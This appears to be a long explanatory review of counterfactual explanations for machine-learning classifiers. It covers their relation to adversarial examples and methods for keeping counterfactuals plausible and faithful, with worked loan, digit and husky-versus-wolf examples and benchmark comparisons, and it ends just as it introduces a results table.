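They attribute the difference to the meaning of the input features. People can judge whether income should affect a loan decision, but not how the redness of one pixel relates to an image being a building. The search treats loan applications and images alike as lists of numbers, so it cannot supply the meaning that single pixels lack.

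This explains why a list of changed pixels makes a poor explanation, but an attack can also change features that people understand. In one of Freiesleben's examples, a loan applicant gets approval by claiming to have two more pets than they really do. Some methods also produce meaningful counterfactuals from pixels, because a row of pixels can form a stroke even though a single pixel means nothing to a person. They can, for instance, change the line at the lower left that distinguishes a 6 from a 5.

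Freiesleben argues that the main difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples is that the classifier must be wrong about an adversarial example. He imagines a perfect classifier, which gives the right answer for every input that has one. It would still have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that closely resembles the original 3, but no adversarial examples, because it never gives a wrong answer.

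He adds a smaller difference. An explanation needs the closest input that changes the classification, while an attacker only needs one that is close enough, and may prefer one a little beyond the boundary because it is more likely to fool other classifiers too. Suppose a woman would get a loan if her income were higher, and a man with that higher income would get it too. If the bank gave her the man's case as her counterfactual, she might conclude that her gender had counted against her, when the higher income alone would have been enough.

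The perfect classifier shows that the definitions differ, but not why a change is meaningless to a person, because a meaningless change can also produce a correct answer. Suppose the invented classifier mistakes another 3 for a 9, and adding a faint grain to the image changes its answer to "3". The new answer is right, so this is not an adversarial example, but the grain is still meaningless to a person.

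| Change that flips the answer | Can a person see what matters? | Is the new answer right? |
|---|---|---|
| A stroke turns a 3 into a 9 | yes | yes |
| An applicant claims two more pets | yes | no |
| A faint grain turns a correct "3" into "9" | no | no |
| A faint grain turns an incorrect "9" into "3" | no | yes |

Browne and Swift focus mainly on the middle column and Freiesleben on the last. For a loan, the last column can be hard to fill in. Browne and Swift observe that when an institution acts on a classifier's output, that output decides the outcome, so there is no independent truth to compare it with. We also can't check whether the changed applicant would have repaid the loan, because that applicant does not exist.

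Freiesleben acknowledges that the right answer may be unknown or hard to obtain. He suggests treating a change as adversarial if it works through features that don't causally influence the outcome, such as the number of pets. But the causes are rarely known, and he doubts that causal models are suitable for pixels at all. He also accepts that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples overlap. A person contesting a decision may want a counterfactual that exposes an error, like the one that changed only a defendant's race.

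Freiesleben doubts that a better distance measure would solve the problem for images. The altered images look almost identical to the originals, so they would also be very close under a measure based on human perception, and the search would still find them. He concludes that part of the problem lies in what the classifier has learned.

### Predictive patterns that people do not see

Freiesleben summarises several proposed reasons why adversarial examples exist. Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2014 that they lie in regions so improbable that neither the training nor the test data contain them. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to the largely linear way classifiers add up their inputs, as in the digit example. Tanay and Griffin replied that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples to exist. They proposed that the decision boundary is tilted so that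 it runs close to the real data, and a short step off the manifold crosses it.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that images contain patterns that really do predict the class, although people do not perceive them and a tiny change can reverse them. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use such a pattern as readily as a tail or a pair of ears.

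"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, and codes two classes as y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, so that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if this average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to every image. The paper's explanation concerns features that are useful but not robust.

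To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered ordinary photographs slightly so that a standard classifier put each one in a different class, then relabelled each photograph with that class. A photograph of a dog, with changes too small to see, might be labelled "cat". To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. The researchers trained new classifiers on it and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

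| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The last row is the most striking because if every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a classifier that learned what dogs visibly look like would call normal dogs cats. The actual classifier's correct answers must therefore come from the invisible patterns. The accuracy in the middle row may not come entirely from those patterns, because the alterations can also add a little visible evidence for the new class. An analysis by Gabriel Goh, which Ilyas and colleagues cite, found that this could account for a small amount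 of the accuracy.

Their hypothesis also explains why an adversarial example made for one classifier often fools another, since both may have learned the same patterns from similar data. They trained five network designs on the mislabelled photographs. The designs that learned most from these photographs also tended to be fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

Ilyas and colleagues show mathematically that, for two classes with bell-shaped distributions, a classifier's vulnerability to small changes comes from a mismatch between the distance measure used to limit the attacker's changes and the distances natural to the data. Suppose the strength of some pattern differs by 0.2 between cats and dogs but varies by only 0.05 within each class. The pattern separates the classes very well, but a change of 0.2 is tiny by straight-line distance. For a given total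 amount of variation, vulnerability is lowest when the data vary equally in every direction.

On this view, the faint grain on the digit could accurately show what the classifier uses. A person finds it meaningless because people do not use the same evidence. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, an explanation cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

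### What later work did to this view

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim to explain every adversarial example. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed some that a new classifier could learn nothing useful from. Those seem to result from faults in the classifier, with no predictive pattern behind them.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how useful the invisible patterns are. They built one set of images containing mainly robust features and another containing mainly non-robust ones. They then trained networks on each set, both in the ordinary way with labels and with methods that don't use labels, such as diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Scores were relative to the same method trained on normal images. On one set of small photographs, the non-robust images scored 0.65 with ordinary training but only 0.14 with a diffusion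 model. The robust images scored 0.88 and 0.86.

Li and colleagues therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts that suit one way of learning. They also found that the supposedly robust images gave little protection when they trained networks in other ways or used stronger attacks. This weakens the idea that the invisible patterns carry general information about cats and dogs. But a counterfactual explains a particular classifier, so a faithful explanation should include any shortcut that classifier relies on.

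Other work suggests that the patterns are less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes artefacts in the data from small patterns that occur together with features people recognise. A perturbation may isolate such a pattern and so make it look like noise. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. They did much better than chance on most of the images. This suggests that they could perceive some of what the computer had responded to, though they might not accept the pattern as a reason for the label.

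A more recent explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Changing one feature then disturbs others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that this is at least one cause of adversarial examples. It would explain why they look like noise, because an attack can work through many features that share only an overlapping direction with the target. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable in this way.

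The two explanations may be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained small networks to reconstruct 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak, from 20 dimensions. When training included adversarial changes, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features, which left less overlap among the rest. However, the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the data were synthetic, so the result may not apply to real images.

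A person reading a strange counterfactual may learn something about the data if the classifier uses a predictive pattern, but may learn only how the network stores features if those features interfere with one another inside it.

### Close to the boundary and close to real examples

A short distance to the decision boundary does not guarantee a useful counterfactual. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) combines this distance with a second quantity called local support, measured by the distance from a point to the twentieth-nearest real example of the target class. A point can be close to the boundary while the region just beyond it contains hardly any such examples.

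A pretrained network, which was left unchanged, turned each input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a simple linear classifier assigned the embedding to a class. The search changed the embedding rather than pixels or words, moving it towards the second most likely class within a fixed radius and a fixed number of steps. It could end in a supported flip, where the answer changed near real examples of the target class, an unsupported flip, where the answer changed but few such examples were nearby, or no flip.

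Classifiers with almost the same accuracy differed widely in how often the search changed their answers. For handwritten digits, classifiers built on two pretrained networks differed by about 1 percentage point in accuracy but by 65 points in the share of inputs for which the search changed the answer. That share differed by 27 points for chest X-rays and 19 for film reviews. Some of this difference may be due to the test, since the search used the same radius for all the networks on a given dataset, and their embeddings may have different scales.

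Gemou and colleagues avoided that problem in a second experiment by keeping the pretrained network fixed and retraining only the linear classifier from different random starting points. With one language network on film reviews, accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places, but the success rate of the search varied by 33 points. Two banks with equally accurate classifiers could therefore differ in how easily they could find a counterfactual for the same applicant.

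Distance to the boundary predicted whether the search would succeed much better than accuracy did, and adding local support improved the prediction further. In one example, the search failed to turn an 8 into a 3 and stopped at a distance of 11.3 from real 3s. When Gemou and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards real examples, the search changed the classifier's answer and ended at a distance of 6.1.

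These results concern embeddings, and a changed embedding may not correspond to any sensible image. Gemou and colleagues could show only the training image nearest to each end point, which is not the counterfactual. Whether a changed embedding counts as well supported also depends on the pretrained network. If an invisible change to a photo of a dog moves its embedding among those of cats, the flip would count as well supported, even though a person would still see a dog.

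## How do methods keep a counterfactual plausible?

The term that pulled Gemou and colleagues' search towards real examples is one of many ways to keep a counterfactual plausible. All of them use data on what real inputs look like, in addition to the classifier. Some methods return a stored example, some check how many real examples lie near a candidate, and others train a generative model and search among the inputs it can produce.

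The methods can give different counterfactuals for the invented bank, which requires a score of 100 (income plus twice savings). The refused applicant has an income of 60 and savings of 10. The smallest total change that would get the loan approved raises savings to 20, which is a third of income and outside the usual range of a tenth to a quarter.

### Returning a real example

The earliest methods searched the records for the closest example in the other class, called the nearest unlike neighbour. Suppose the most similar customer the bank has approved has an income of 84 and savings of 13. That record becomes the counterfactual, with a total change of 24 + 3 = 27. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) still uses this approach because the result is always a realistic case.

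A real example may differ from the original in too many ways to explain anything. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, imagine an app that predicts whether somebody is over the alcohol limit for driving. An 80 kg man has had six units in an hour on an empty stomach, and the app predicts that he is over the limit. A good counterfactual is an identical man who drank the same amount over an hour and a half and was under the limit. A bad one is a woman of the same weight who was also under the limit, but who had eaten and drank 6.5 units over three hours. Her case differs from the first man's in four ways, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

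Keane and Smyth counted a counterfactual as good if it differed from the original case in at most two features, and compared pairs of cases from opposite classes in 20 standard datasets. Good pairs made up less than 1% of the total in every dataset except the blood-alcohol one, where they made up 1.5%. The share was low partly because numerical values had to match exactly to count as the same, but it stayed very low when values within 1% of each other counted as equal.

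The share of good pairs is a strict measure, though, because each person needs to be in only one. The blood-alcohol data contain 19 million pairs, so 1.5% is about 285,000, or roughly 60 for each of the 9,291 cases if they were evenly spread.

Keane and Smyth's remedy, in *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021), is to reuse the good pairs that do exist. The method finds a good pair whose first member resembles the person. It builds a new case, keeping the person's own values wherever the pair's two members match and taking the rest from the second member. A man of 85 kg, otherwise like the one in the example, would get the same change to an hour and a half. The method then checks that the classifier puts the new case in a different class. If it doesn't, the method tries values from cases similar to the second member.

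*NICE* (2021) instead starts from the nearest unlike neighbour and copies its values into the original, one feature at a time, until the class changes. For the bank's applicant, copying the income is enough, since 84 + 2 × 10 = 104. The total change falls from 27 to 24, and only one feature differs. But an applicant with an income of 84 and savings of 10 may never have existed, so both remedies lose the advantage of real examples, which are guaranteed to describe actual cases.

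### Staying where the data are dense

Another approach keeps the search for the smallest change but forbids sparsely populated regions. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, give this version of the problem, which they take from Artelt and Hammer:

minimise d(x, x′) such that f(x′) = y′ and q(x′) ≥ ε

Here q(x′) is the density of the target class at x′, or roughly how common such inputs are in that class, and ε is the lowest density allowed. If the bank counts the whole band of usual applicants, and nothing outside it, as dense enough, the answer is an income of 66.7 and savings of 16.7. The total change is 13.3, slightly more than the original 10. This point lies where the decision boundary meets the edge of the band. A search for the smallest change goes no further into the dense region than necessary, so its answer may be only just plausible.

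The true density is unknown, so methods have to estimate it. A common estimate is the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours. Suppose the ten customers nearest to the point with an income of 60 and savings of 20 are 9 away on average, while those customers are on average 3 away from their own ten nearest. The LOF is then about 9 / 3 = 3, which marks an outlier, whereas a value near 1 is normal. (The full formula also evens out very small distances.) Because the comparison is local, a millionaire among a few other millionaires isn't an outlier, even if they are all far apart.

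*ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) uses the local outlier factor (LOF) as a strict rule and gives an infinite penalty to any candidate whose LOF exceeds a set threshold. *CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one part of a reward. This part is 1 for an LOF of 1 or less and e^(1 − LOF) above that, so an LOF of 3 earns about 0.14.

The LOF depends on which examples count as neighbours. The handwritten 3 with the faint grain differs from the original by only 1.4 in straight-line distance. If the nearest real 3s were 6 away from the original, they would be about √(6² + 1.4²) = 6.2 away from the grainy version, so it would look normal among digits in general. Only a comparison with real 9s would show that something is wrong. Similarly, the applicant with 66.7 and 16.7 may resemble many applicants but few successful ones.

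A normalising flow is a generative model that can also calculate the density at any point. PPCEF, a method in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (2024), uses one to measure density for the target class.

### Adding an autoencoder and a prototype

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. After training on real examples, it should rebuild similar inputs well and unfamiliar inputs badly, so its reconstruction error can be used to penalize implausible counterfactuals. The contrastive explanation method (CEM), from 2018, adds this penalty to a search for small, sparse changes to the input.

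Van Looveren and Klaise added a pull towards a prototype, meaning a typical member of the target class. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, give the quantity that their method minimises:

c × L_pred + β × L₁ + L₂ + L_AE + L_proto

L_pred is the penalty for missing the target class, weighted by c. L₁ and L₂ measure the change by Manhattan and straight-line distance, and β weights L₁. L_AE is the reconstruction error. L_proto is the distance to the prototype, which is the average code of the five target-class examples whose codes are nearest.

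For the bank, an autoencoder that compresses each applicant to a single number might learn that savings are about 15% of income and reconstruct every applicant with that ratio. The implausible answer, an income of 60 and savings of 20, would have a reconstruction error of about 11. Now suppose the five nearest approved customers have an average income of 90 and average savings of 15. If the search gave equal weight to the squared distance from the applicant and the squared distance from this average, it would stop halfway between the two, at an income of 75 and savings of 12.5. That point scores exactly 100, with a total change of 17.5 and a reconstruction error of about 1.

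With images, the reconstruction penalty may miss the changes it is meant to prevent. If an autoencoder removes the faint grain from the 3, the squared error is the squared length of the grain, about 2. If it fails to reproduce a pen stroke of 40 white pixels, the squared error could be as high as 40, and the penalty would then be lower for the grain than for the stroke.

In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021), Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent compared the prototype method with Wachter and colleagues' plain search on handwritten digits. The prototype method changed the images more than twice as much, but a second, separately trained classifier agreed with the new class for only 38% of its images, compared with 73% for the plain search. Hvilshøj and colleagues found that the prototype method's images usually looked no better. They used a software library's default settings,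 so other weights might have given better results.

### Searching inside a generative model

REVISE, a method by Joshi and colleagues, searches among the codes of a generative model instead of penalising strange inputs. The model is a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder trained so that nearby codes produce similar, realistic examples. Its second half, the decoder G, turns a code z into an input. As Delaney and colleagues describe it, REVISE minimises:

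loss(f(G(z)), y′) + λ × ‖G(z) − x‖₁

The first part penalises inputs that the classifier doesn't assign to the target class. The second is the Manhattan distance between the decoded input and the original. The search starts from the original's code and takes small steps until the classifier's prediction changes.

If the bank's decoder can only produce applicants whose savings are 15% of their income, the search moves along that line until the score reaches 100, at an income of 76.9 and savings of 11.5, for a total change of 18.5. Both features change because a step in the code usually affects everything the decoder produces, which is why REVISE may not give sparse answers. The decoder also can't reproduce the applicant exactly, and would rebuild the savings of 10 as about 9 even before the search begins.

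REVISE sometimes returns nothing at all. Delaney and colleagues cite earlier work in which it failed for 22% of handwritten digits, and in their own tests it failed for many hurried drawings of everyday objects. One was a drawing of a helicopter that a classifier had taken for a mushroom. They tried to turn the answer into "helicopter" with four methods:

| Method | What it did to the drawing |
|---|---|
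| Plain search for the smallest change | changed a few pixels, imperceptibly |
| CEM | changed a few pixels, imperceptibly |
| Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method | changed a few pixels, imperceptibly |
| REVISE | returned no counterfactual |

The people who made the drawings had only 20 seconds each and left some unfinished. Delaney and colleagues suggest that such drawings may have made it harder for the generative models to learn what the classes look like. The failures may therefore be due more to these drawings than to searching codes in general. CCHVAE, a related method for tabular data, also searches with a variational autoencoder and almost always found a valid counterfactual in a recent benchmark.

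### Requiring a path through the data

A point can be plausible in itself but separated from the original by a region with no data. FACE, which Poyiadzi and colleagues proposed in 2020, looks for a route through real examples. It links each example to its neighbours, gives links through regions with little data a higher weight, and finds the route with the lowest total weight to an example that the classifier assigns to the target class.

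Suppose the bank once approved an unusual customer with an income of 58 and savings of 25. This customer is 17 away from the applicant, closer than the one with 84 and 13, so a search for the nearest unlike neighbour would return an outlier. If FACE links only customers who are at most 10 apart, no route leads to the outlier, because no customer in the usual band is that close to it. But a route leads from the applicant, with 60 and 10, through customers with 67 and 11, then 75 and 12, to the one with 84 and 13. FACE returns that customer, and the route shows that there are people with similar finances at each step.

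FACE still takes its counterfactual from the records, so the counterfactual can differ from the original case in many features, and the method can fail if there are gaps in the data. One person may also be unable to move along a chain made up of different customers, which is a matter of actionability.

Without the unusual customer, the applicant would receive these answers:

| Method | Income | Savings | Total change |
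|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Smallest change within the usual band | 66.7 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| Pull towards a prototype | 75 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Search inside a generative model | 76.9 | 11.5 | 18.5 |
| Copying values from a real customer | 84 | 10 | 24 |
| Nearest approved customer, or a path to one | 84 | 13 | 27 |

The first answer tells the applicant that their savings were too low, and the fifth that their income was. The others change both.

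### Diffusion models

A diffusion model can turn pure noise into a realistic picture by removing the noise step by step. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that a method makes a counterfactual by adding some noise to the original image and letting the model remove it. At each step, the method also changes the image slightly so that the classifier favours the target class more. Much of the original structure survives because the starting image is only partly noise.

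The nudge is hard to calculate because the image is still noisy and the classifier is designed for clean ones. DiME, the first method of this kind, completes a whole denoising run to get a clean image for each nudge, which is very slow. FastDiME estimates the clean image in a single step and is about 20 times as fast. However, *FiRe* (2026) points out that errors in such estimates can make the nudges unstable.

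Other methods try to control what changes. *MaskDiME* (2026) lets the model alter only the regions the classifier is sensitive to, and moves those regions as the image develops. ACE (unrelated to Guerrero and Rojas's method of the same name) first makes an adversarial example, then uses the diffusion model's denoising to turn the invisible change into a visible, realistic one. DVCE gets its nudges partly from a second classifier that is robust to adversarial changes.

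### Flow models

CounterFlow, the method that Sevellec and colleagues propose, doesn't go through noise. It learns to carry an image directly from one class to another, using a technique called flow matching. During training, the method takes a batch of images from each of two classes and pairs each image x₀ in the first with the most similar image x₁ in the second, as judged by an autoencoder's codes. It then picks a random point on the straight line between them:

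x_t = (1 − t) × x₀ + t × x₁

A network takes this blend, the time t and the two classes as input, and learns to predict the direction x₁ − x₀. Since the same blend can come from many pairs, the network learns an average direction. A second training term favours directions in which a small step makes the classifier more confident of the target class, and this term has more weight towards the end of the path. To explain a new image, CounterFlow starts from that image and follows the predicted directions in 40 small steps, with no further search.

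On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, CounterFlow reached the target class for every image, while FastDiME did so for only 16% and used about 900 times as much computation. FastDiME relied on ready-made diffusion models, which may not have suited such small images. Sevellec and colleagues did not test larger photographs.

In most of the examples shown, the classifier's answer changes in the early steps. The later steps make the image look like a proper member of the new class. Since those later changes weren't needed to change the answer, it is unclear whether they belong in an explanation of the classifier's decision.

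Furman and colleagues' CounterFlowNet is for tables of data and, despite its name, doesn't use flow matching. It is a generative flow network, which builds an answer in steps. At each step, it chooses a feature and a new value for it, or stops. It learns to produce each possible counterfactual with a probability proportional to a reward:

R = R_v^λv × R_d^λd × R_p^λp × R_s^λs

The four parts reward reaching the target class, staying close to the original, being plausible (the LOF term above) and changing few features. The exponents, between 0 and 1, set how much each part counts, and an exponent of 0 switches its part off. Because the parts are multiplied, the others can't offset a very low value for one. If two counterfactuals differ only in their LOFs, which are 1 and 2, and plausibility has full weight, CounterFlowNet should produce the one with the LOF of 1 about 2.7 times as often as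 the other. It can therefore offer the same person several answers without a separate reward for diversity.

### How much closeness does plausibility cost?

Furman and colleagues compared CounterFlowNet with several other methods, including a version of DiCE that picks its counterfactuals from real cases. The table shows the counterfactuals' average distance from the original in numerical features and an outlier score based on the local outlier factor (LOF); lower is better for both.

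| Data | Distance, CounterFlowNet | Distance, DiCE | Outlier score, CounterFlowNet | Outlier score, DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Bank marketing | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Credit card default | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Consumer credit | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Peer-to-peer loans | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

On all five datasets, CounterFlowNet's counterfactuals were closer to the original inputs, while DiCE's were more plausible. The trade-off varied a good deal. On the income data, DiCE's changes were more than twice as large as CounterFlowNet's for a small gain in plausibility. On the peer-to-peer loans, they were about 1.5 times as large, and the outlier score was six-sevenths lower.

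The trade-off is steeper for some heartbeat recordings in *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026). The paper's method made changes about six times as large as those of another method, M-CELS (1.446 against 0.245 by Manhattan distance), but scored better on plausibility (0.016 against 0.302, where lower is better). The plausibility score compares the shapes of curves while allowing for differences in timing.

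Guerrero and Rojas found a similar pattern on records of blood donors. Counterfactuals from a rival method, BayCon, were less than half as far from the original records as ACE's (0.82 against 1.83), but they scored only 0.32 for plausibility, where 1 is best, compared with 0.85 for ACE. On records of nursery-school applications, both methods changed one feature by one step, but ACE scored 1 and BayCon 0.37, so changes of the same size can differ greatly in plausibility. ACE had an advantage in these comparisons because it discards candidates with a poor LOF, and the plausibility score is also based on the LOF.

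*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, covering 14 methods and 18 datasets, and it found no method that was best at everything. The plain search and another method that aims for small changes gave some of the closest counterfactuals, but these could fall in regions with little data. Counterfactuals from Keane and Smyth's case-based method fitted the data best but were much further from the original. PPCEF's were the second closest among the main methods compared and also had a high density. However, the benchmark measures plausibility with a normalising flow, the same kind of model that PPCEF uses in its search, so this result may favour PPCEF.

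Closeness can even help plausibility. When Furman and colleagues gave closeness more weight in CounterFlowNet's reward, its counterfactuals for the income data became more plausible and less varied. This is probably because the original is a real person, so a small change to one or two features often leads to another realistic person. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compared eight methods on 140 datasets and also found that greater plausibility often meant less diversity, especially where features depend strongly on one another.

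### Plausibility scores can disagree

These comparisons depend on how researchers measure plausibility. Several scores are in common use besides the LOF and the density:

| Score | What it measures | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | how many random cuts it takes to separate the point from the rest of the data | more cuts |
| Distance to the target class | how far away real examples of that class are | lower |
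| IM1 | reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the target class, divided by that of one trained on the original class | lower |
| IM2 | how far a target-class autoencoder and a general one disagree about the counterfactual | lower |
| Fréchet inception distance (FID) | how far a whole set of counterfactuals differs from real images in a network's internal features | lower |
| Oracle score | how often a separately trained classifier gives the same answer | higher |

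Each of these measures has weaknesses. The nearest target-class example may itself be an outlier, so *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) averages the distance over a sample of target-class examples. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) warns that autoencoders can react strongly to small changes, which would make IM1 and IM2 inconsistent. FID compares sets of images, so a generator could score well by returning realistic images unrelated to the originals. The oracle may share the classifier's weaknesses. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) uses a stricter version of the oracle test that requires two independently trained classifiers to agree.

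Hvilshøj and colleagues applied several scores to three methods, using handwritten digits and photographs of faces. For the faces, the task was to add or remove make-up. One method uses the same network to classify images and to generate counterfactuals, so it explained a different classifier from the other two methods.

| Images and method | Size of change | IM1 | FID | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
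| Digits, plain search | 16 | 0.99 | 50 | 73% |
| Digits, prototype method | 43 | 0.99 | 308 | 38% |
| Digits, generative method | 99 | 0.88 | 91 | 93% |
| Faces, plain search | 147 | 0.98 | 206 | 83% |
| Faces, prototype method | 344 | 0.99 | 484 | 33% |
| Faces, generative method | 684 | 1.03 | 98 | 90% |

Hvilshøj and colleagues thought the generative method's images looked the most realistic for both the digits and the faces. The generative method also had the best IM1 score for the digits, but the plain search scored slightly better for the faces. The FID results were the reverse. Only the oracle score ranked the generative method first for both. Hvilshøj and colleagues suspect that very small changes score well because autoencoders and feature networks are barely sensitive to them.

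IM2 did worse in one example, where it gave a better score to an almost completely black image than to a legible 8, presumably because an image with little in it is easy to rebuild. The scores also depend on details unrelated to image quality. When Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the pixel values from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0 and 1 and retrained the scoring networks, the plain search's IM2 rose more than fourfold and its oracle score fell from 73% to 48%, although the counterfactuals were the same.

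Delaney and colleagues' results for REVISE are just as contradictory. Its handwritten digits had the best LOF score of the four methods, by a wide margin, but the worst IM1, and the classifier was less confident about them than about any other method's. REVISE would therefore have ranked as either the most or the least plausible method, depending on which of the two scores a researcher reported.

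## Does a plausible counterfactual still describe the classifier?

A counterfactual can look realistic and do well on every plausibility score but still mislead people about the classifier, because part of the change may come from the generative model that produced it.

An invented classifier for telling wolves from huskies responds only to snow. It averages the brightness of the background, on a scale from 0 to 1, and answers "wolf" at 0.6 or above. In one photograph, a husky stands on a lawn with a brightness of 0.4, so the classifier correctly answers "husky". The plain search for the smallest change brightens every background pixel by 0.2 and leaves the dog unchanged. The lawn looks faded and the picture makes little sense, but the search changes only the part of the image that the classifier uses.

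A search inside a strong generative model might return something quite different. Suppose the model learned from photographs in which wolves nearly always stand in snow and huskies rarely do. As the search adds snow, the model also gives the animal longer legs and yellow eyes. The classifier calls the result a wolf, and the picture looks right, so a reader will probably think the classifier relied on the legs and eyes. Swapping the backgrounds would reveal the mistake, because this classifier calls the husky a wolf on snow and the wolf a husky on the lawn.

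A counterfactual is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the classifier has learned rather than what the explanation method adds. It can change the classifier's answer without being faithful. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Patrick Altmeyer and three colleagues used three methods to turn a handwritten 9 into a 7 for the same classifier. A plain search returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original. A method by Schut and colleagues returned something like an adversarial example, and REVISE, which searches inside a generative model, produced a much more believable 7. The classifier was highly confident that all three were 7s, so we can't use its answer to judge which image is most faithful.

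### Answers with no real examples behind them

Checking whether a real example supports a counterfactual can keep it tied to the data without a generative model. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path that never crosses the decision boundary connects it to a training example that the classifier correctly puts in the same class. A computer can't check every point on a path, so in practice they accept a chain of points, all in the target class and each within a small distance of the next.

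They illustrate the problem with a very simple classifier trained on two crescent-shaped groups of points. It classified 98% of the test data correctly, but it assigned a small square inside one group's region to the other class, although the square contained no training examples of that class. A counterfactual in this square would be unjustified.

To find out how common such pockets are, Laugel and colleagues drew a sphere around each test case, extending to the nearest correctly classified example of another class. They scattered random points through the sphere, kept those the classifier put in that other class, and linked neighbouring points into groups. If a group didn't include a real example, they searched a wider area until the group reached one or stopped growing.

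They then ran three counterfactual methods on the riskiest cases, where more than a quarter of the nearby points in the other class were unjustified.

| Data and classifier | Cases with unjustified points nearby | Justified results, HCLS | Justified results, Growing Spheres | Justified results, LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Crescents, random forest | 37% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
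| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 86% | 84% | 100% |
| Reoffending, random forest | 81% | 94% | 94% | 98% |

The methods therefore failed in up to 37% of the risky cases. Laugel and colleagues conclude that such methods are vulnerable, but the results on real-world data are better than that suggests. The three methods failed in only 2% to 6% of the risky cases in the reoffending data, whereas picking a nearby point of the other class at random would fail more than a quarter of the time.

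A justified counterfactual isn't necessarily plausible. The invented bank approves everyone on one side of a straight line, so a path can connect any approved point to a real approved customer without crossing the line. This includes the implausible applicant with no income and savings of 50. Laugel and colleagues mention unfinished experiments suggesting that adversarial examples tend to be justified, so the 3 with the faint grain might be justified too.

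Avoiding the pockets can also hide faults in the classifier. A doctor has little use for an explanation that rests on no known medical case, but somebody checking the classifier would want to know that the pocket exists.

### Plausible only as far as the classifier allows

Altmeyer and colleagues put faithfulness first. Their method, ECCCo, does without a separate generative model and relies on what the classifier itself has learned about the target class. It minimises:

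loss(f(x′), y′) + λ₁ × d(x, x′) + λ₂ × E(x′, y′) + λ₃ × Ω(x′)

The first two terms are the familiar penalties for missing the target class and for moving away from the original. E is the energy, the classifier's raw score for the target class with its sign reversed. The classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its raw scores. Suppose one picture scores 2 for "wolf" and −3 for "husky", and another scores 9 and 4. Both get a 99.3% probability of being a wolf, but their energies are −2 and −9. If we read the classifier as a model of what wolves look like, the picture with the lower energy is e⁷, or about 1,100, times as typical. The energy term favours that picture, even though the probabilities are equal.

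Ω penalises ambiguous inputs using conformal prediction, which replaces the classifier's single answer with a set of all the classes that fit reasonably well. The cut-off is based on examples kept out of training. In a simple version, if 10% of those examples got a probability below 0.3 for their true class, the set for a new input would contain every class with a probability of at least 0.3. A picture with 0.55 for "wolf" and 0.45 for "husky" would get both labels and a penalty, while one with 0.95 and 0.05 would get only "wolf".

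For the snow classifier, ECCCo would whiten the background further and leave the husky unchanged, because the animal doesn't affect the score. The picture's implausibility would accurately reflect how the classifier works.

To measure faithfulness, Altmeyer and colleagues generate examples of the target class from the classifier. They start with a random input and take many small, slightly noisy steps that lower its energy. Unfaithfulness is the average distance from a counterfactual to these generated inputs, and implausibility is the average distance to real examples. The table shows their results on Californian housing data for two kinds of classifier, one combining ordinary neural networks and the other combining joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic inputs as well as to classify them. Lower values are better throughout.

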